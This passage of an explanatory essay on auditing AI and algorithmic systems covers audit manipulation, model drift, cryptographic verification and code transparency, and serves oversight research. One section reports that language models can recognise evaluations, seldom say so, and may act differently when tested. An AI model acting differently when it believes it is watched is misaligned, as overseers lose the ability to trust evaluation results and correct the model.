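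An auditor can also change a model's activations and see whether its reply changes. But the result can mislead. When Sheshadri and colleagues altered models' activations to make the models more honest, the models often admitted to faults they didn't have. The auditing agent wasted time on false leads, and its success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3%.

For now, interpretability is most useful for suggesting where to look. When the sparse autoencoder pointed to AI regulation, the agent asked the model about policy until the answers revealed its bias. Anyone with access to the model could repeat those questions, and the developer could dispute the result without arguing about what a feature means. An auditor who relies on a probe directly should report how often it is wrong on cases like the one in dispute. Without that figure, a negative result from a lie detector is weak evidence that a model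 is honest, because even a very accurate detector may miss a new kind of lie.

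## How can an auditor know that the system examined is the system in use?

An audit describes the system the auditor examined, but the public is affected by the system that runs afterwards. Someone may have deliberately made the two different. They can also differ without anyone cheating, because suppliers update software and some AI models behave differently when they detect a test.

### Volkswagen's diesel cars

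New cars in the United States must meet emissions limits in a laboratory test. The car stands on rollers and follows a fixed sequence of speeds while instruments analyse its exhaust. A team at West Virginia University measured exhaust on the road instead, in work commissioned by the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) describes how the team drove three diesel cars over five Californian routes, including motorways, city streets and mountain roads.

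Two of the cars also took the official test at a laboratory run by California's air regulator, where they emitted 0.022 and 0.016 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre, well under the limit of about 0.043. On the road, the first emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the second 5 to 20 times. The report did not name the cars, but slides from CAFEE (2019), the university's emissions centre, identify these two as Volkswagens, a Jetta and a Passat. The remaining car, a BMW X5, exceeded the limit only on the mountain route.

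Some innocent explanations were easy to rule out. None of the cars showed a fault code, and their mileage was too low for the catalysts to have worn out. Their engines were already warm when the road tests began, which should have made emissions lower than in a laboratory test with a cold start. But the measurements could not show why the cars behaved so differently, and bad engineering remained a possible explanation. Thompson and colleagues confined their conclusions to the three cars.

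According to the ICCT, US authorities accused Volkswagen in 2015 of using illegal defeat devices in half a million diesel vehicles. A defeat device makes emission controls less effective in normal driving than in the test. In Volkswagen's cars, the device was engine software that recognised the official test and ran the controls fully only during it. The laboratory measurements were accurate, but they did not show how the cars behaved in normal driving.

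The road tests succeeded because the software could not detect them and because Volkswagen had no part in them. The team got its cars from two rental agencies and a private owner, according to WVU Magazine's *Double Exposure* (2016). Laboratory results for the same cars also helped, because without them a high emissions reading on a mountain road could have been attributed to the terrain. A short road test could still have missed the problem. The Passat's emissions averaged six times the limit on a trip of nearly 4,000 kilometres, but stayed below it on flat stretches at a steady 120 kilometres an hour.

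### When the audited party knows the questions

Regulators can have the same problem with an online search tool. Meta's Ad Library lets outsiders search the advertisements on its platforms. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) recounts a Reuters investigation, which found that Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators used to look for scams. Meta repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the scam advertisements it found. Japan did not introduce the advertiser checks that Meta had feared, and Meta added the tactic to a "general global playbook" for other countries, according to the Reuters report as published by Carrier Management (2025).

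The Blaze's *Meta accused of deleting scam ads to dodge government regulation* reports that Meta said it deleted the advertisements to get rid of scams, not to hide them. The deletions did remove real scams. But once a company deletes the scams that a regulator's searches would find, the search results are no longer evidence about the advertisements the regulator did not search for.

A company may need to give very few false answers to hide a disparity. Suppose an auditor sends a lender 400 applications, 200 from each of two groups, and compares the approval rates. Changing one answer moves that group's rate by half a percentage point, so changing two can hide a one-point gap.

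Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, prove that an auditor cannot detect such changes if the only evidence is what comes through an interface the provider controls. As long as the altered answers meet the fairness standard, an honest and fair provider could have given exactly the same ones. More queries don't help, because the provider can alter those answers too. (They didn't help Goyal, Cen and Ho's decision-only probes either.)

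Yan and Zhang assume a more honest provider, who answers truthfully during the audit but may switch to another model afterwards. The new model must give the same answers to the questions already asked, since the auditor could ask them again. They also assume that the auditor knows what type of model the provider uses. An audit is "manipulation-proof" if no permitted switch could change the measured gap by more than a small amount. Knowing the type can help if the model is simple. For a scorecard with a few unknown point values, some well-chosen questions may determine most of the other answers.

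In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) prove that this advantage disappears if the provider's type of model can fit any data. The auditor then learns nothing about other applicants from an answer about one, so no way of choosing questions is better than picking them at random. If there are a million possible applicants and the auditor asks about 1,000, the provider can still change the other 999,000 answers. Real models are not quite this flexible, but their experiments confirmed that more flexible models are harder to audit in this way.

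### Independent evidence

The theorem about altered answers assumes that the provider can tell which questions come from the auditor. Unannounced queries sent one at a time through ordinary accounts are hard for the provider to recognize, just as the road tests were for Volkswagen's software. Official auditors often can't use them. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, note that regulators currently have to notify platforms before an audit.

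An auditor who has given notice can still check the system's answers against independent knowledge. Suppose a regulator has photographs that people have labelled as smiling or not smiling, and asks a platform's model to classify them. A platform that alters its answers to equalise the results for men and women will usually make more mistakes. The regulator can flag the platform if its error rate is higher than would be expected from a model whose answers had not been altered.

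The auditor has to keep the labels private, because Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that a platform that knows what the auditor considers plausible can choose answers that look both fair and honest, provided such answers exist. The method also fails if the labels show no gap between the groups, because making an unfair model's answers fairer then brings them closer to the labels.

In simulations, manipulation could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points. As the number of test cases rose from 100 to 5,000, the gap that a platform could hide without being caught shrank towards zero for the smiling task. On the other tasks, which were harder, a platform could still hide some of the gap. Honest models make more mistakes on hard tasks, so the regulator has to tolerate more errors and can mistake manipulation for ordinary error.

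An auditor can also compare the answers it receives with what ordinary users see. The 2023 paper by Garcia Bourrée and colleagues shows that this can work even when the two sources don't match perfectly. In one experiment, the auditor had to infer people's gender from their names and was right 94.2% of the time. With 127 comparisons, an honest platform would appear inconsistent about 7 times. If the platform had altered a tenth of the relevant answers, the auditor would expect about 19 inconsistencies. In the experiment, 127 comparisons out of 750 queries were enough to detect manipulation 70% of the time. The 94.2% estimate must not come from the platform, because the platform could exaggerate the expected error to hide its own changes.

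### Hiding the questions

The auditor can also hide which answers it examines. In the protocol that Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues propose, the auditor and the provider agree on a long list of cases. The provider runs its model on all of them and commits cryptographically to the results. The auditor then looks up a random part of the list, using encryption that hides its choice from the provider. A few of these cases serve as checks because the auditor already has the true answer from another source, such as the provider's public service.

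If the provider alters m of N answers and the auditor has k checks, each with an 80% chance of going unrecognised, the probability of catching at least one alteration is:

1 − (1 − 0.8 × m/N)<sup>k</sup>

The researchers calculated how likely an auditor making 50 checks would be to catch a provider hiding half of the racial gap in a model trained on the COMPAS data. In an ordinary audit, the provider would alter 39 of 1,389 answers, and the auditor would have a 68% chance of catching it. Under the protocol, the provider would alter 156 of 2,778 answers, and the chance would rise to 90%. On a hate-speech dataset where the smallest group made up 8% of cases, the protocol raised the chance with 50 checks from 1.5% to only 2.8%.

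These figures assume that the provider, which can't see which cases count, removes the entire gap from the long list to be as sure as possible of passing. A provider willing to take an even chance of failing would alter only about 78 answers, the same share as in the ordinary audit, and would be no easier to catch. The protocol also covers only the cases on the agreed list, which may not represent the people the system deals with.

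### Audits that expire

A system can change during or after an audit even when nobody intends to deceive the auditor. Godinot and colleagues mention a study of political polarisation on Facebook in 2020, during which the platform changed its algorithm without notice. Organisations that use a language model over the internet face this problem all the time, because the company that serves the model decides when to change it.

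Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, measured how long a fairness audit of such models remains accurate. The models read a start-up pitch and decided whether to invest and how much. The pitch stayed the same, but the founder's name and university varied across 216 profiles, and each model judged every profile 25 times. Facchini tested four models in September 2025 and returned in September and October 2026, making 248,400 calls in total, including tests of newer models and other pitches.

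Only one of the original four models, a dated version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, was still available in the same way a year later. In 2025 it offered founders from elite universities about €17,000 more on average, and in 2026, with an identical prompt, about €13,000 more. A joint test of nine effects, including gender and origin, found that the overall pattern had changed (p = 0.005). But no single effect passed the stricter test, which accounted for the small number of founder names (36) and the number of effects tested. The results are reasonable evidence that something changed, but they don't establish what changed or why, and the 2025 records don't show which model answered.

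Every model favoured elite founders in every run of this pitch, but the size and form of the bias differed between older and newer models. DeepSeek's 2025 model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others, and its 2026 successor did so 33 points more often. Yet among founders who received funding, the difference in amount fell from about €30,000 to about €9,000. An auditor who checked only those amounts would have concluded that the bias had shrunk.

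Facchini argues that a class of models shares the bias, but the audit evidence covers only one model on one date. After the provider changes the model, an old result may still be right, but someone has to test the new model to find out. Facchini's theory came after the first two rounds of data, so those rounds illustrate it more than they test it.

Users may get little warning before a model changes. Providers' stated notice periods ranged from none to six months, and no contract that Facchini examined guaranteed a stable model. In the two cases where stated and actual notice could be compared, the provider had promised six months and gave three. Employers in New York City, by contrast, can rely on a bias audit of a hiring tool for up to a year.

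### When to audit again

A model's name may not identify a fixed version. Some names are aliases, which providers redirect to newer models. Since 8 October 2026, requests for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash have gone to Gemini 3.8 Flash, a change Google disclosed in its changelog. Other names refer to a dated version that is supposed to stay the same, but the provider may still change its safety filters, its default settings or the computers it runs on. OpenAI says it changes its infrastructure a few times a year and that this can affect the output of an unchanged model.

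Facchini wants every response to identify the version that produced it, and wants users to record that version with the exact prompt. A retirement notice, a redirect or a new identifier would then trigger another audit. An organisation that runs its own model would also need another audit after changing it. The disparities that DWP published in 2025, for example, will not describe its advances model once the department retrains it.

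A system can change while its identifier stays the same. The reported version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was the same in September and October 2026, but the model's preference for elite founders grew from about €37,000 to about €71,000. Facchini repeated each model's test only once, so the increase could be ordinary variation between runs.

The user can monitor the system continuously by running the same set of cases at regular intervals and looking for changes larger than the model's normal variation, which takes several early runs to establish. A weekly check with a 5% false-alarm rate would produce two or three false alarms a year, unless the user adopts a method designed for repeated testing, such as the betting approach. The cases should stay private, since a provider that knew them could keep the answers to them stable while other answers changed.

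### Models that recognise tests

Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to recognise a test, but some language models can do so without being programmed to. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. The models ranked a test transcript as more likely to be a test than a real one 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model from each of the three companies with closed models did best.

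Asking a model directly whether a conversation looks like real use shows whether it can tell, but not whether it would consider the question unprompted. The scores also depended on which model wrote the transcript, which explained about 11% of their variation on real transcripts. All the models tended to judge conversations written by Claude models as more like real use. Li and colleagues also could not verify that the models answered honestly.

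Auditors can't rely on a model to mention that it has noticed a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites the UK AI Security Institute's tests of two versions of Claude Opus. When asked afterwards, version 4.5 identified evaluations 12.5% of the time and version 4.6 45.5% of the time. But the share of tests in which the model mentioned this without being asked fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. An auditor who counted only spontaneous remarks would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of being tested.

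Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does. Li and colleagues point out that a model might behave well because it thinks it is being assessed, or badly because it thinks a simulation has no consequences. Researchers have made models more or less aware of tests by altering their activations, and *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* notes that the effects on safety-related behaviour varied in size and direction. A test result may therefore be too favourable or too harsh, and an auditor can't correct it by a standard amount.

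Statistical evidence can be much weaker if the model recognises when it is being tested. Suppose a model passes 3,000 tests, but recognised 2,700 of them as tests and would have behaved well in those regardless of how it behaves in real use. Only the other 300 are informative, so the upper limit on the failure rate from the 3/n rule is 1% instead of 0.1%. In practice the auditor doesn't know which tests the model failed to recognise, or whether there were any.

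An evaluator can make a test more like real use by removing the last few messages of a real conversation and letting the model under test continue it. But when Li and colleagues replaced up to nine messages in this way, the style of the original model still affected how much the conversation seemed like a test. They recommend publishing a measure of how recognisable each test is alongside its results, so that readers can judge how much weight to give the results.

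*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple probes could distinguish test prompts from real ones using the activations of all six models examined. An auditor with white-box access can try to weaken the signal these probes detect, repeat the test and see whether the model behaves differently. A change suggests that the original result might not carry over to real use, but no change may only mean that the auditor failed to remove the model's awareness of being tested.

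Examining a sample of real interactions is the closest equivalent to testing a car on the road, but it requires access to people's private conversations.

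## Can a system be built so that others can verify what it did?

An auditor who examines a system already in use has to look for signs that it differs from the one the organisation described. Kroll and colleagues propose that organisations design their systems to produce this evidence from the start. They do not think full disclosure would be enough. In tax audits, for example, publishing the rules for choosing which returns to examine would help people cheat, and publishing the returns would expose private information. Even someone who had seen both couldn't tell whether officials had followed the rules in their case or singled them out.

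A system has procedural regularity if the organisation using it fixed its rules in advance and applied them consistently. Designers can let outsiders verify this by using formal verification, cryptographic commitments, zero-knowledge proofs and random choices that outsiders can check, even while the rules and the data stay secret.

### Proving that a program meets its specification

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. Suppose a council has a £1,000 hardship fund and specifies that its program must never pay out more than that. The program works like this:

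1. Set "paid" to 0 and "left" to 1,000.
2. Take the next request. If the amount is no more than "left", pay it, add it to "paid" and subtract it from "left". Otherwise, refuse it.
3. Repeat step 2 until there are no more requests.

Given requests for £600, £500 and £300, the program pays the first, refuses the second and pays the third. A test can confirm this, but there are infinitely many other lists of requests. The proof covers them all with an invariant, which is that "paid" and "left" always add up to 1,000 and "left" is never below zero. This is true at the start. A refusal changes neither number. A payment moves the same amount from "left" to "paid", and can't take "left" below zero because the program has just checked that enough is left. The invariant therefore holds after any number of requests, so "paid" can never exceed 1,000.

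Undecidability does not prevent this, because the council needs a proof about only one program. But the proof can mislead if its assumptions are wrong. A mistaken request for −£200 would raise "left" to £1,200, letting the program pay £1,200 to other people. The invariant would still hold, because "paid" would include the −£200.

The same approach works for much larger programs. *seL4* (Heiser, 2026) describes the proofs for a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls what every other program can access. The proofs show that the kernel's code does what its specification requires, and that the specification protects the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data. A memory error like Heartbleed therefore cannot occur in the kernel. In 2021 the US defence research agency DARPA invited hackers to take over a drone protected by seL4, and none succeeded.

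The first proof took 11 person-years and ran to 200,000 lines, for 8,500 lines of code. The whole project, including design and programming, took about 25 person-years, according to Trustworthy Systems, the group behind it. Heiser says the effort grows with the square of the specification's size, so a specification ten times as long would take about a hundred times as much work.

The proofs about the seL4 kernel assume that the processor works as documented and that some start-up code is correct. They apply only when the kernel runs on a single processor core, and they do not rule out information leaks through the timing of operations. *What the Proofs Assume* presents a list of assumptions like this as an advantage, because people who want to trust the system can check a few specific assumptions instead of thousands of lines of code.

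### When AI writes the proof

People wrote most of seL4's proofs by hand, and a computer checked them. Latent Space's *The War Against Slop and an Emerging Weapon to Fight it* explains that AI models can now do much of the writing. AI suits this work unusually well because a proof checker such as Lean examines every step, so nobody has to trust the author. Dalal, in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, describes using Anthropic's model to put the main theorems from 30 pages of new cryptographic arguments into Lean. Verification is also reaching the low-level software that runs AI models. Sutter (2026), in *A Team of Researchers from Columbia and CertiK Introduce TensorLean*, reports that researchers proved 83 of 149 small programs for graphics processors correct and found 38 bugs.

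It is still unclear how much cheaper a verified benefits program would be. AI reduces the labour of writing proofs, but people still have to decide what to prove. Lorica (2026) and Leo de Moura, the creator of Lean, discuss the growing importance of such specifications in *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*

An overseer also has to check that the theorem proved is the one they wanted. Suppose an agency asks an AI model to prove that its program never treats older people worse. The model might instead prove that the program never reads anyone's date of birth, which is easier but leaves out indirect effects. Lean would accept that proof because it is valid. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, warn that an AI translating mathematics into Lean can change its meaning. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) therefore recommends testing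 AI-written Lean code before relying on it, and notes that Lean itself has had a bug that affected its soundness.

### Commitments

Verification shows what a program does, but not that an agency used that program. To show that it did, Kroll and colleagues use cryptographic commitments, which they compare to sealed envelopes.

1. The agency takes a file, such as its source code, and adds a long random number, the opening key. It runs both through a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters. Finding another file that gives the same string is practically impossible.
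2. The agency publishes the string, which reveals nothing about the file.
3. Later, the agency shows the file and the key to a court. The court runs the hash function again and compares the result with the published string.

The opening key prevents outsiders from guessing the file's contents. If no key were used and the file contained only "approve" or "refuse", an outsider could hash both words and see which one matched.

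A corrupt tax authority might decide whom to investigate and then write a rule that picks them out. This becomes much harder if the authority has to commit to its rule well before the returns arrive. Commitments could also reveal unauthorised changes to software. Kroll and colleagues mention that US election officials have sometimes replaced certified voting software with newer, uncertified versions.

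An agency can still cheat by committing to gibberish or by pretending to lose the key. The court would then know something was wrong and could assume the worst, but it wouldn't know what the agency had done.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose Ben wants to convince Ann, who is colour-blind, that two balls differ in colour, without telling her which is red. Ann hides the balls behind her back, swaps them or not, and shows them again. Ben says whether she swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, he could only guess, and his chance of being right 20 times in a row would be less than one in a million. After 20 correct answers, Ann is convinced that the colours differ, but she still doesn't know which ball is red.

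An agency can use the same idea for a decision by committing separately to its rule, the facts of a case and the outcome, then proving that applying the rule to the facts gives the outcome. Nobody else has to see any of the three. If every decision refers to the same commitment to the rule, the public can also verify that the agency applied the same rule to everyone.

To prove a calculation, the agency first turns each step into equations. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) gives division as an example. To prove that 17 divided by 5, rounded down, is 3, the agency shows that 17 = 5 × 3 + 2 and that the remainder, 2, lies between 0 and 4. No other whole-number answer meets both conditions.

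A large calculation has too many equations to check one by one, so the proof system combines them into polynomials, expressions such as x<sup>2</sup> + 3x + 2. The verifier then checks these at a random value of x. Two different polynomials of degree d are equal at no more than d values of x. If the degree is a million and the verifier picks from 2<sup>100</sup> values, a false polynomial has less than one chance in 10<sup>24</sup> of passing. Extra random numbers prevent the values the agency reveals from exposing its data.

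The agency can also prove facts about the rule itself. For instance, it can show that a credit score doesn't depend on gender by having the program score each applicant twice, once with the gender reversed, and proving that the two scores match.

### Random choices that others can check

Source code can show that a lottery program draws winners fairly, but Kroll and colleagues point out that it can't show that officials ran the program only once. They might have repeated the draw until they liked the result. The remedy is to have the program calculate all its random choices from one starting number, the seed, so that anyone with the seed can repeat the draw. Nobody with an interest in the result should be able to choose the seed. A simplified version with single digits works like this:

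1. The agency secretly picks a digit, say 7, and publishes a commitment to it.
2. A public draw produces another digit, say 5.
3. The agency reveals the 7. The two digits add up to 12, and the last digit, 2, becomes the seed.

The agency didn't know the 5 when it chose the 7, and the people running the public draw didn't know the 7, so neither could control the seed alone. The agency must also fix the order of the applications before it knows the seed, because otherwise it could move a friend's application into a winning position.

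This risk exists even in professionally run draws. Kroll and colleagues describe an employee of a US lottery association who installed software on the computer that controlled the draw and used what he learned to buy winning tickets.

### Redesigning the visa lottery

When Kroll and colleagues wrote, the US diversity visa lottery offered permanent residence to 50,000 people a year, to increase immigration from under-represented countries. The State Department put each country's applicants in random order and took winners from the top of the list, using a formula to set the number for each country. In the 2012 lottery, programming errors and poor management led the department to announce incorrect results. Some applicants also suspected that the lottery favoured people who had helped the United States, a suspicion that could endanger winners in their home countries.

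Publishing the program would not have dispelled such doubts. It took its random numbers from the computer's operating system, so nobody could repeat a draw. Publishing the list of applicants would have violated their privacy. The proposed redesign has four stages:

1. Well before anyone applies, the department publishes commitments to its source code and to a secret random number.
2. When applications close, it publishes commitments to all of them.
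3. A public ceremony, like those of state lotteries, produces a second random number. The program combines the two numbers with details of each application to determine the order.
4. The department announces the results with a zero-knowledge proof that the committed program, applied to the committed applications, produced them.

An applicant who loses, or a charity she trusts, can check the proof and confirm that the department committed to its program before she applied. If the department gives her the opening key for her own application, she can also confirm that the application entered the draw unaltered. She learns nothing about the other applicants from these checks.

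| Kind of cheating | Does the redesign exclude it? |
|---|---|
| Changing the program after seeing who applied | Yes |
| Using a different program for some applicants | Yes |
| Repeating the draw until a friend wins | Yes, unless the department also controls the public ceremony |
| Altering or dropping an application | Only if applicants can check their own entries |
| Committing to a program that breaks the law | No, someone has to read the program |
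| Inventing applicants | No |

Fictitious applicants would be a serious loophole. If 10,000 people from a country apply for 100 places and an official adds 1,000 fictitious entries, about nine of the winners will be fictitious. The official could then give those places to anyone. Kroll and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from secure electronic voting to prevent this, but acknowledge that doing so is technically difficult.

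### Auditing learned models without seeing them

The visa lottery has a short set of rules, but a learned model may have billions of weights. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues showed in 2024 that similar methods could work for small neural networks. In their protocol, a company commits to its training data and weights and proves that training on that data produced those weights. An outsider can then request an audit, and the company publishes the result with a proof that the calculation was correct.

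The tests used models that classify images or recommend films. Proving one training step on a single image took between 47.5 and 328.3 seconds, depending on the precision of the arithmetic, but checking the proof took about a hundredth of a second. Estimating whether the recommender ranked a film unfairly low cost $0.42 for a margin of 5 percentage points and $10.59 for a margin of 1 point. Checking about 1,000 training images for copyrighted work cost $108, and an audit that compared two complete training runs cost $8,456.

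Language models are much larger. A 2024 system called zkLLM took 388.3 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion weights, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). In 2025, *zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues, presented a faster method that took about 22 seconds for the small model GPT-2. In April 2026, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* still called such proofs "computationally prohibitive" for models with tens of billions of weights. It proposed relying instead on special hardware that certifies which software it ran.

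Two systems made that judgement out of date in November. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, proved all the calculations of a 32-billion-weight model on 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words) in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor, at a cost of 6.4 cents. The proof took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a model and prove that its replies came from that model. Solberg reports that FlashProve handles about 111 tokens a second for a model with 400.7 billion weights, of which each token uses only about 16 billion. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, puts FlashProve's proving time at 71 to 93 times what the model takes to process the text.

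These prices are low enough for many public decisions. At 6.4 cents each, proofs for all of DWP's 1.4 million advances would cost about $90,000 a year. The cost could be lower, because a fraud model is probably much smaller than a language model. For services with heavy live traffic, *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends proving only a sample of the calculations or using trusted hardware.

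Sable's proofs cover a complete reply, including the random choice of words, but they are not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model's weights, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public. FlashProve hides the weights, but by default each proof covers only one token, and it doesn't cover random choices.

Both also apply their proofs to a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers. Providers normally use rounded decimals, and the results can vary slightly with the hardware and the number of requests it handles at once. In Sable, the whole-number version's most likely next token matched the original model's 86.3% of the time. A provider therefore has to serve the whole-number version for the proof to cover the model its customers use.

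Song tries to avoid this by recording the normal calculation and proving that randomly chosen pieces of it are correct to within rounding error. If half the pieces are wrong, the chance that 105 random samples all miss them is 2<sup>−105</sup>, which is negligible even if a dishonest provider makes 2<sup>64</sup> attempts. But under the default settings, a provider could get just under half of the calculation wrong every time and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10% would make proving take about 6.6 times as much work.

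Proofs about training cover less. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proving times of 15.7 to 130.6 seconds for models with 125 million to 13 billion weights, but the test used only 512 tokens, and a full training run involves vastly more. A company can prove more about how it trained a simpler model. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a method for proving that a decision tree, a model made of successive yes-or-no questions, met fairness constraints during training.

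### What a valid proof leaves open

A program can meet its specification and still be useless. One that refused every request would meet a specification that only forbade spending more than the council's £1,000. The council could add a requirement to pay any request the fund can cover, but then whoever applied first could take everything. Heiser accepts that nobody can prove a specification includes everything people expect, because those expectations are informal. The seL4 team could only identify particular expectations, such as confidentiality, and prove that the specification met them.

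Fairness is harder to specify, partly because different measures of it can conflict. *Trustworthy AI*, a review of formal methods for machine learning, adds that whether a model is fair depends on the people it is used on. Nobody expects a recruitment model to be fair for every imaginable population of applicants, so somebody has to specify which populations to consider, including future ones that may differ from the data. Proving that a model never uses nationality is easier, but it would not rule out a disparity like the one in DWP's model.

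A proof can also start from false inputs. A commitment shows that an agency has not changed a record since a certain date, but not that the record was ever true. If caseworkers wrongly labelled honest claimants as fraudsters, a company could still prove that it trained its model on those labels. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol does not protect against deliberately corrupted data. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) found that a model can pass a cryptographic audit on test data its provider knew beforehand and still perform badly in use, so auditors need data the provider has not seen.

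Many decisions also include a step that no program carries out. DWP could prove that its committed model flagged a claimant's request, but an employee decides whether to refuse it. The proof would not show whether the employee had a good reason for the decision.

Finally, an agency can apply an unjust rule with perfect consistency. A lender that refuses everyone over 55 under a rule it fixed years ago satisfies procedural regularity. Kroll and colleagues accept this and regard procedural regularity as a basis for investigating whether a rule is fair or lawful. A court that strikes down a rule can also use the commitments to find every other decision made under it.

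## Does publishing code and records make a system accountable?

Cryptographic proofs let outsiders check a system whose rules stay secret. An organisation can instead publish its code or records for anyone to read.

### The case for publication

Publishing rules gives officials a reason to avoid ones they could not defend. Publication also lets critics find mistakes that the organisation missed, and it helps people affected by a decision find out whether they have grounds to appeal. The Knight Institute essay *Transparency's AI Problem* gives the example of Michigan, where the unemployment agency had technology companies automate its benefit applications in 2013. The system malfunctioned, and the agency wrongly accused tens of thousands of people of fraud. An accused person can contest such an accusation more easily if they know that a program made it and what information the program used.

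The US Freedom of Information Act of 1966 rests on similar reasoning. Anyone can ask a federal agency for its records without giving a reason, though the Act has exemptions. Campaigners have used the Act to obtain a computer model on which the Environmental Protection Agency based its greenhouse gas policy.

In *Seeing without knowing*, Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford set out ten limits of transparency as a way to govern algorithms. They object to the assumption that people who can see a system will know how it works and be able to govern it. A reader can have all the code and still not understand what the system does. Even people who understand a system may be unable to govern it. A user who discovers that a social network favours paying customers can pay, complain or leave, but can't change the rule.

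### Who reads what is published?

Kemper and Kolkman (2019) argue in *Transparent to whom?* that publication produces accountability only if there is a critical audience, meaning people with the time, skill and motivation to examine and challenge what is published.

One example is the 2050 Calculator, a British government model of energy use and emissions that anyone could inspect. Its developers noticed that very few people looked at the documentation. They also felt that people were less inclined to dispute the results once the model was open, so publishing it had increased trust without leading to more checking.

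Expert readers have limits too. The US Congressional Budget Office reviewed Pensim2, a government simulation model. It was well qualified to do so because it used the same type of model, but this also made it unlikely to ask whether that type was a good choice. One of Pensim2's developers told an interviewer that they had no idea how some of its parameters had been derived. A model's owner may also replace it before a reader has understood it.

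This evidence comes from interviews and observation in eight cases, and the developers' impression of the 2050 Calculator does not measure public trust. The argument also leaves out deterrence, which requires only that officials think somebody might look. But the argument fits the history of Heartbleed, a flaw in public code.

### Twitter's code in 2023

On 31 March 2023 Twitter, later renamed X, published much of the code that chooses posts for its "For You" feed. Its owner, Elon Musk, promised that anyone could work out with reasonable accuracy what users would probably see.

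The system predicts how likely a user is to like, repost or reply to each post. It multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results to get the post's score. Twitter's published weights included 0.5 for a like and 13.5 for a reply, so a 10% chance of a like added 0.05 to the score and a 1% chance of a reply added 0.135. The weights reflect the company's judgement about which reactions are worth encouraging.

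Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, considered this formula the most important thing Twitter revealed, but pointed out in an essay for the Knight Institute that it wasn't in the code. Engineers adjust the weights often and store them separately, so Twitter had to publish them in another file. The release also left out the trained models and the data on users' past behaviour. Without these, nobody could run the system to find out why a particular post had appeared. For most kinds of rule-breaking post, Twitter also withheld the code used to train the detection models.

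Outsiders could still learn from the code that Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by four for users who followed them and by two for users who didn't. Narayanan cautioned that this did not mean two to four times as many views, because a post's reach depends on how users respond and how the system then reacts to those responses. Only Twitter could run the experiments needed to measure the effect.

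The code also contained labels such as "author_is_elon" and "author_is_republican", which caused an outcry. Messing (2023), in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, explained that the labels were used to track how posts by Musk and by prominent Democrats and Republicans were performing, and that Twitter could consult these statistics when testing new features. Anil Dash, a technology executive, told Fortune (2023) that the explanation was probably boring, but called the release "a political declaration". Twitter soon deleted the labels from the public code, but this does not show whether it stopped collecting the statistics.

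Other readers misunderstood the code. Some reported that Twitter was suppressing posts about Ukraine, but Messing traced the code in question to Spaces, the company's audio product. The code did have a critical audience, which spent part of its effort correcting other readers' mistakes. But researchers also needed data to study the feed, and Twitter had raised the price of that data to about $500,000 a year.

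### Thirteen dead ends

In September 2025, X added about 65,000 lines to its public code, many of which connected the feed to Grok, the company's large language model. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) examined the resulting code, roughly 615,000 lines, in *A Code-Level Audit of X*.

They started with the code that assembles a user's feed and traced each decision back to whatever produced it, skipping code that the current feed doesn't use. In 13 places they could trace no further because the decision depended on something X had not published, such as a model, a list or a setting. The table gives some examples.

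| What the code shows | What an outsider can't find out from it |
|---|---|
| The ranking model receives the author's paid verification status | Whether verification raises a post's score, and by how much |
| Filters can remove posts that Grok labels as spam, violent, gory or adult | How Grok decides, and whether X has switched the filters on |
| The system can give "evergreen" posts extra routes into the feed | Who selects those posts, and by what criteria |
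| The main model predicts 15 kinds of engagement | Which kinds X rewards |

All 30 ranking weights in the code had a default value of zero, which makes the weighted sum zero for every post. X's live system presumably replaces these defaults. Some adjustments made later in the scoring had more informative defaults. If a user doesn't follow the author of a reply, for example, the code multiplies the reply's score by 0.75 for the unfollowed author and by 0.75 again for being a reply, leaving 56% of the original score. X can override these numbers too.

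Bekavac and Mayer also found that Grok can label a post's political leaning as left, right or neutral. According to a comment in the code, the label does not affect recommendations, and nothing in the release contradicts this. But the system can record how many posts of each kind it showed a particular user, and outsiders can't tell whether X's unpublished software uses those records.

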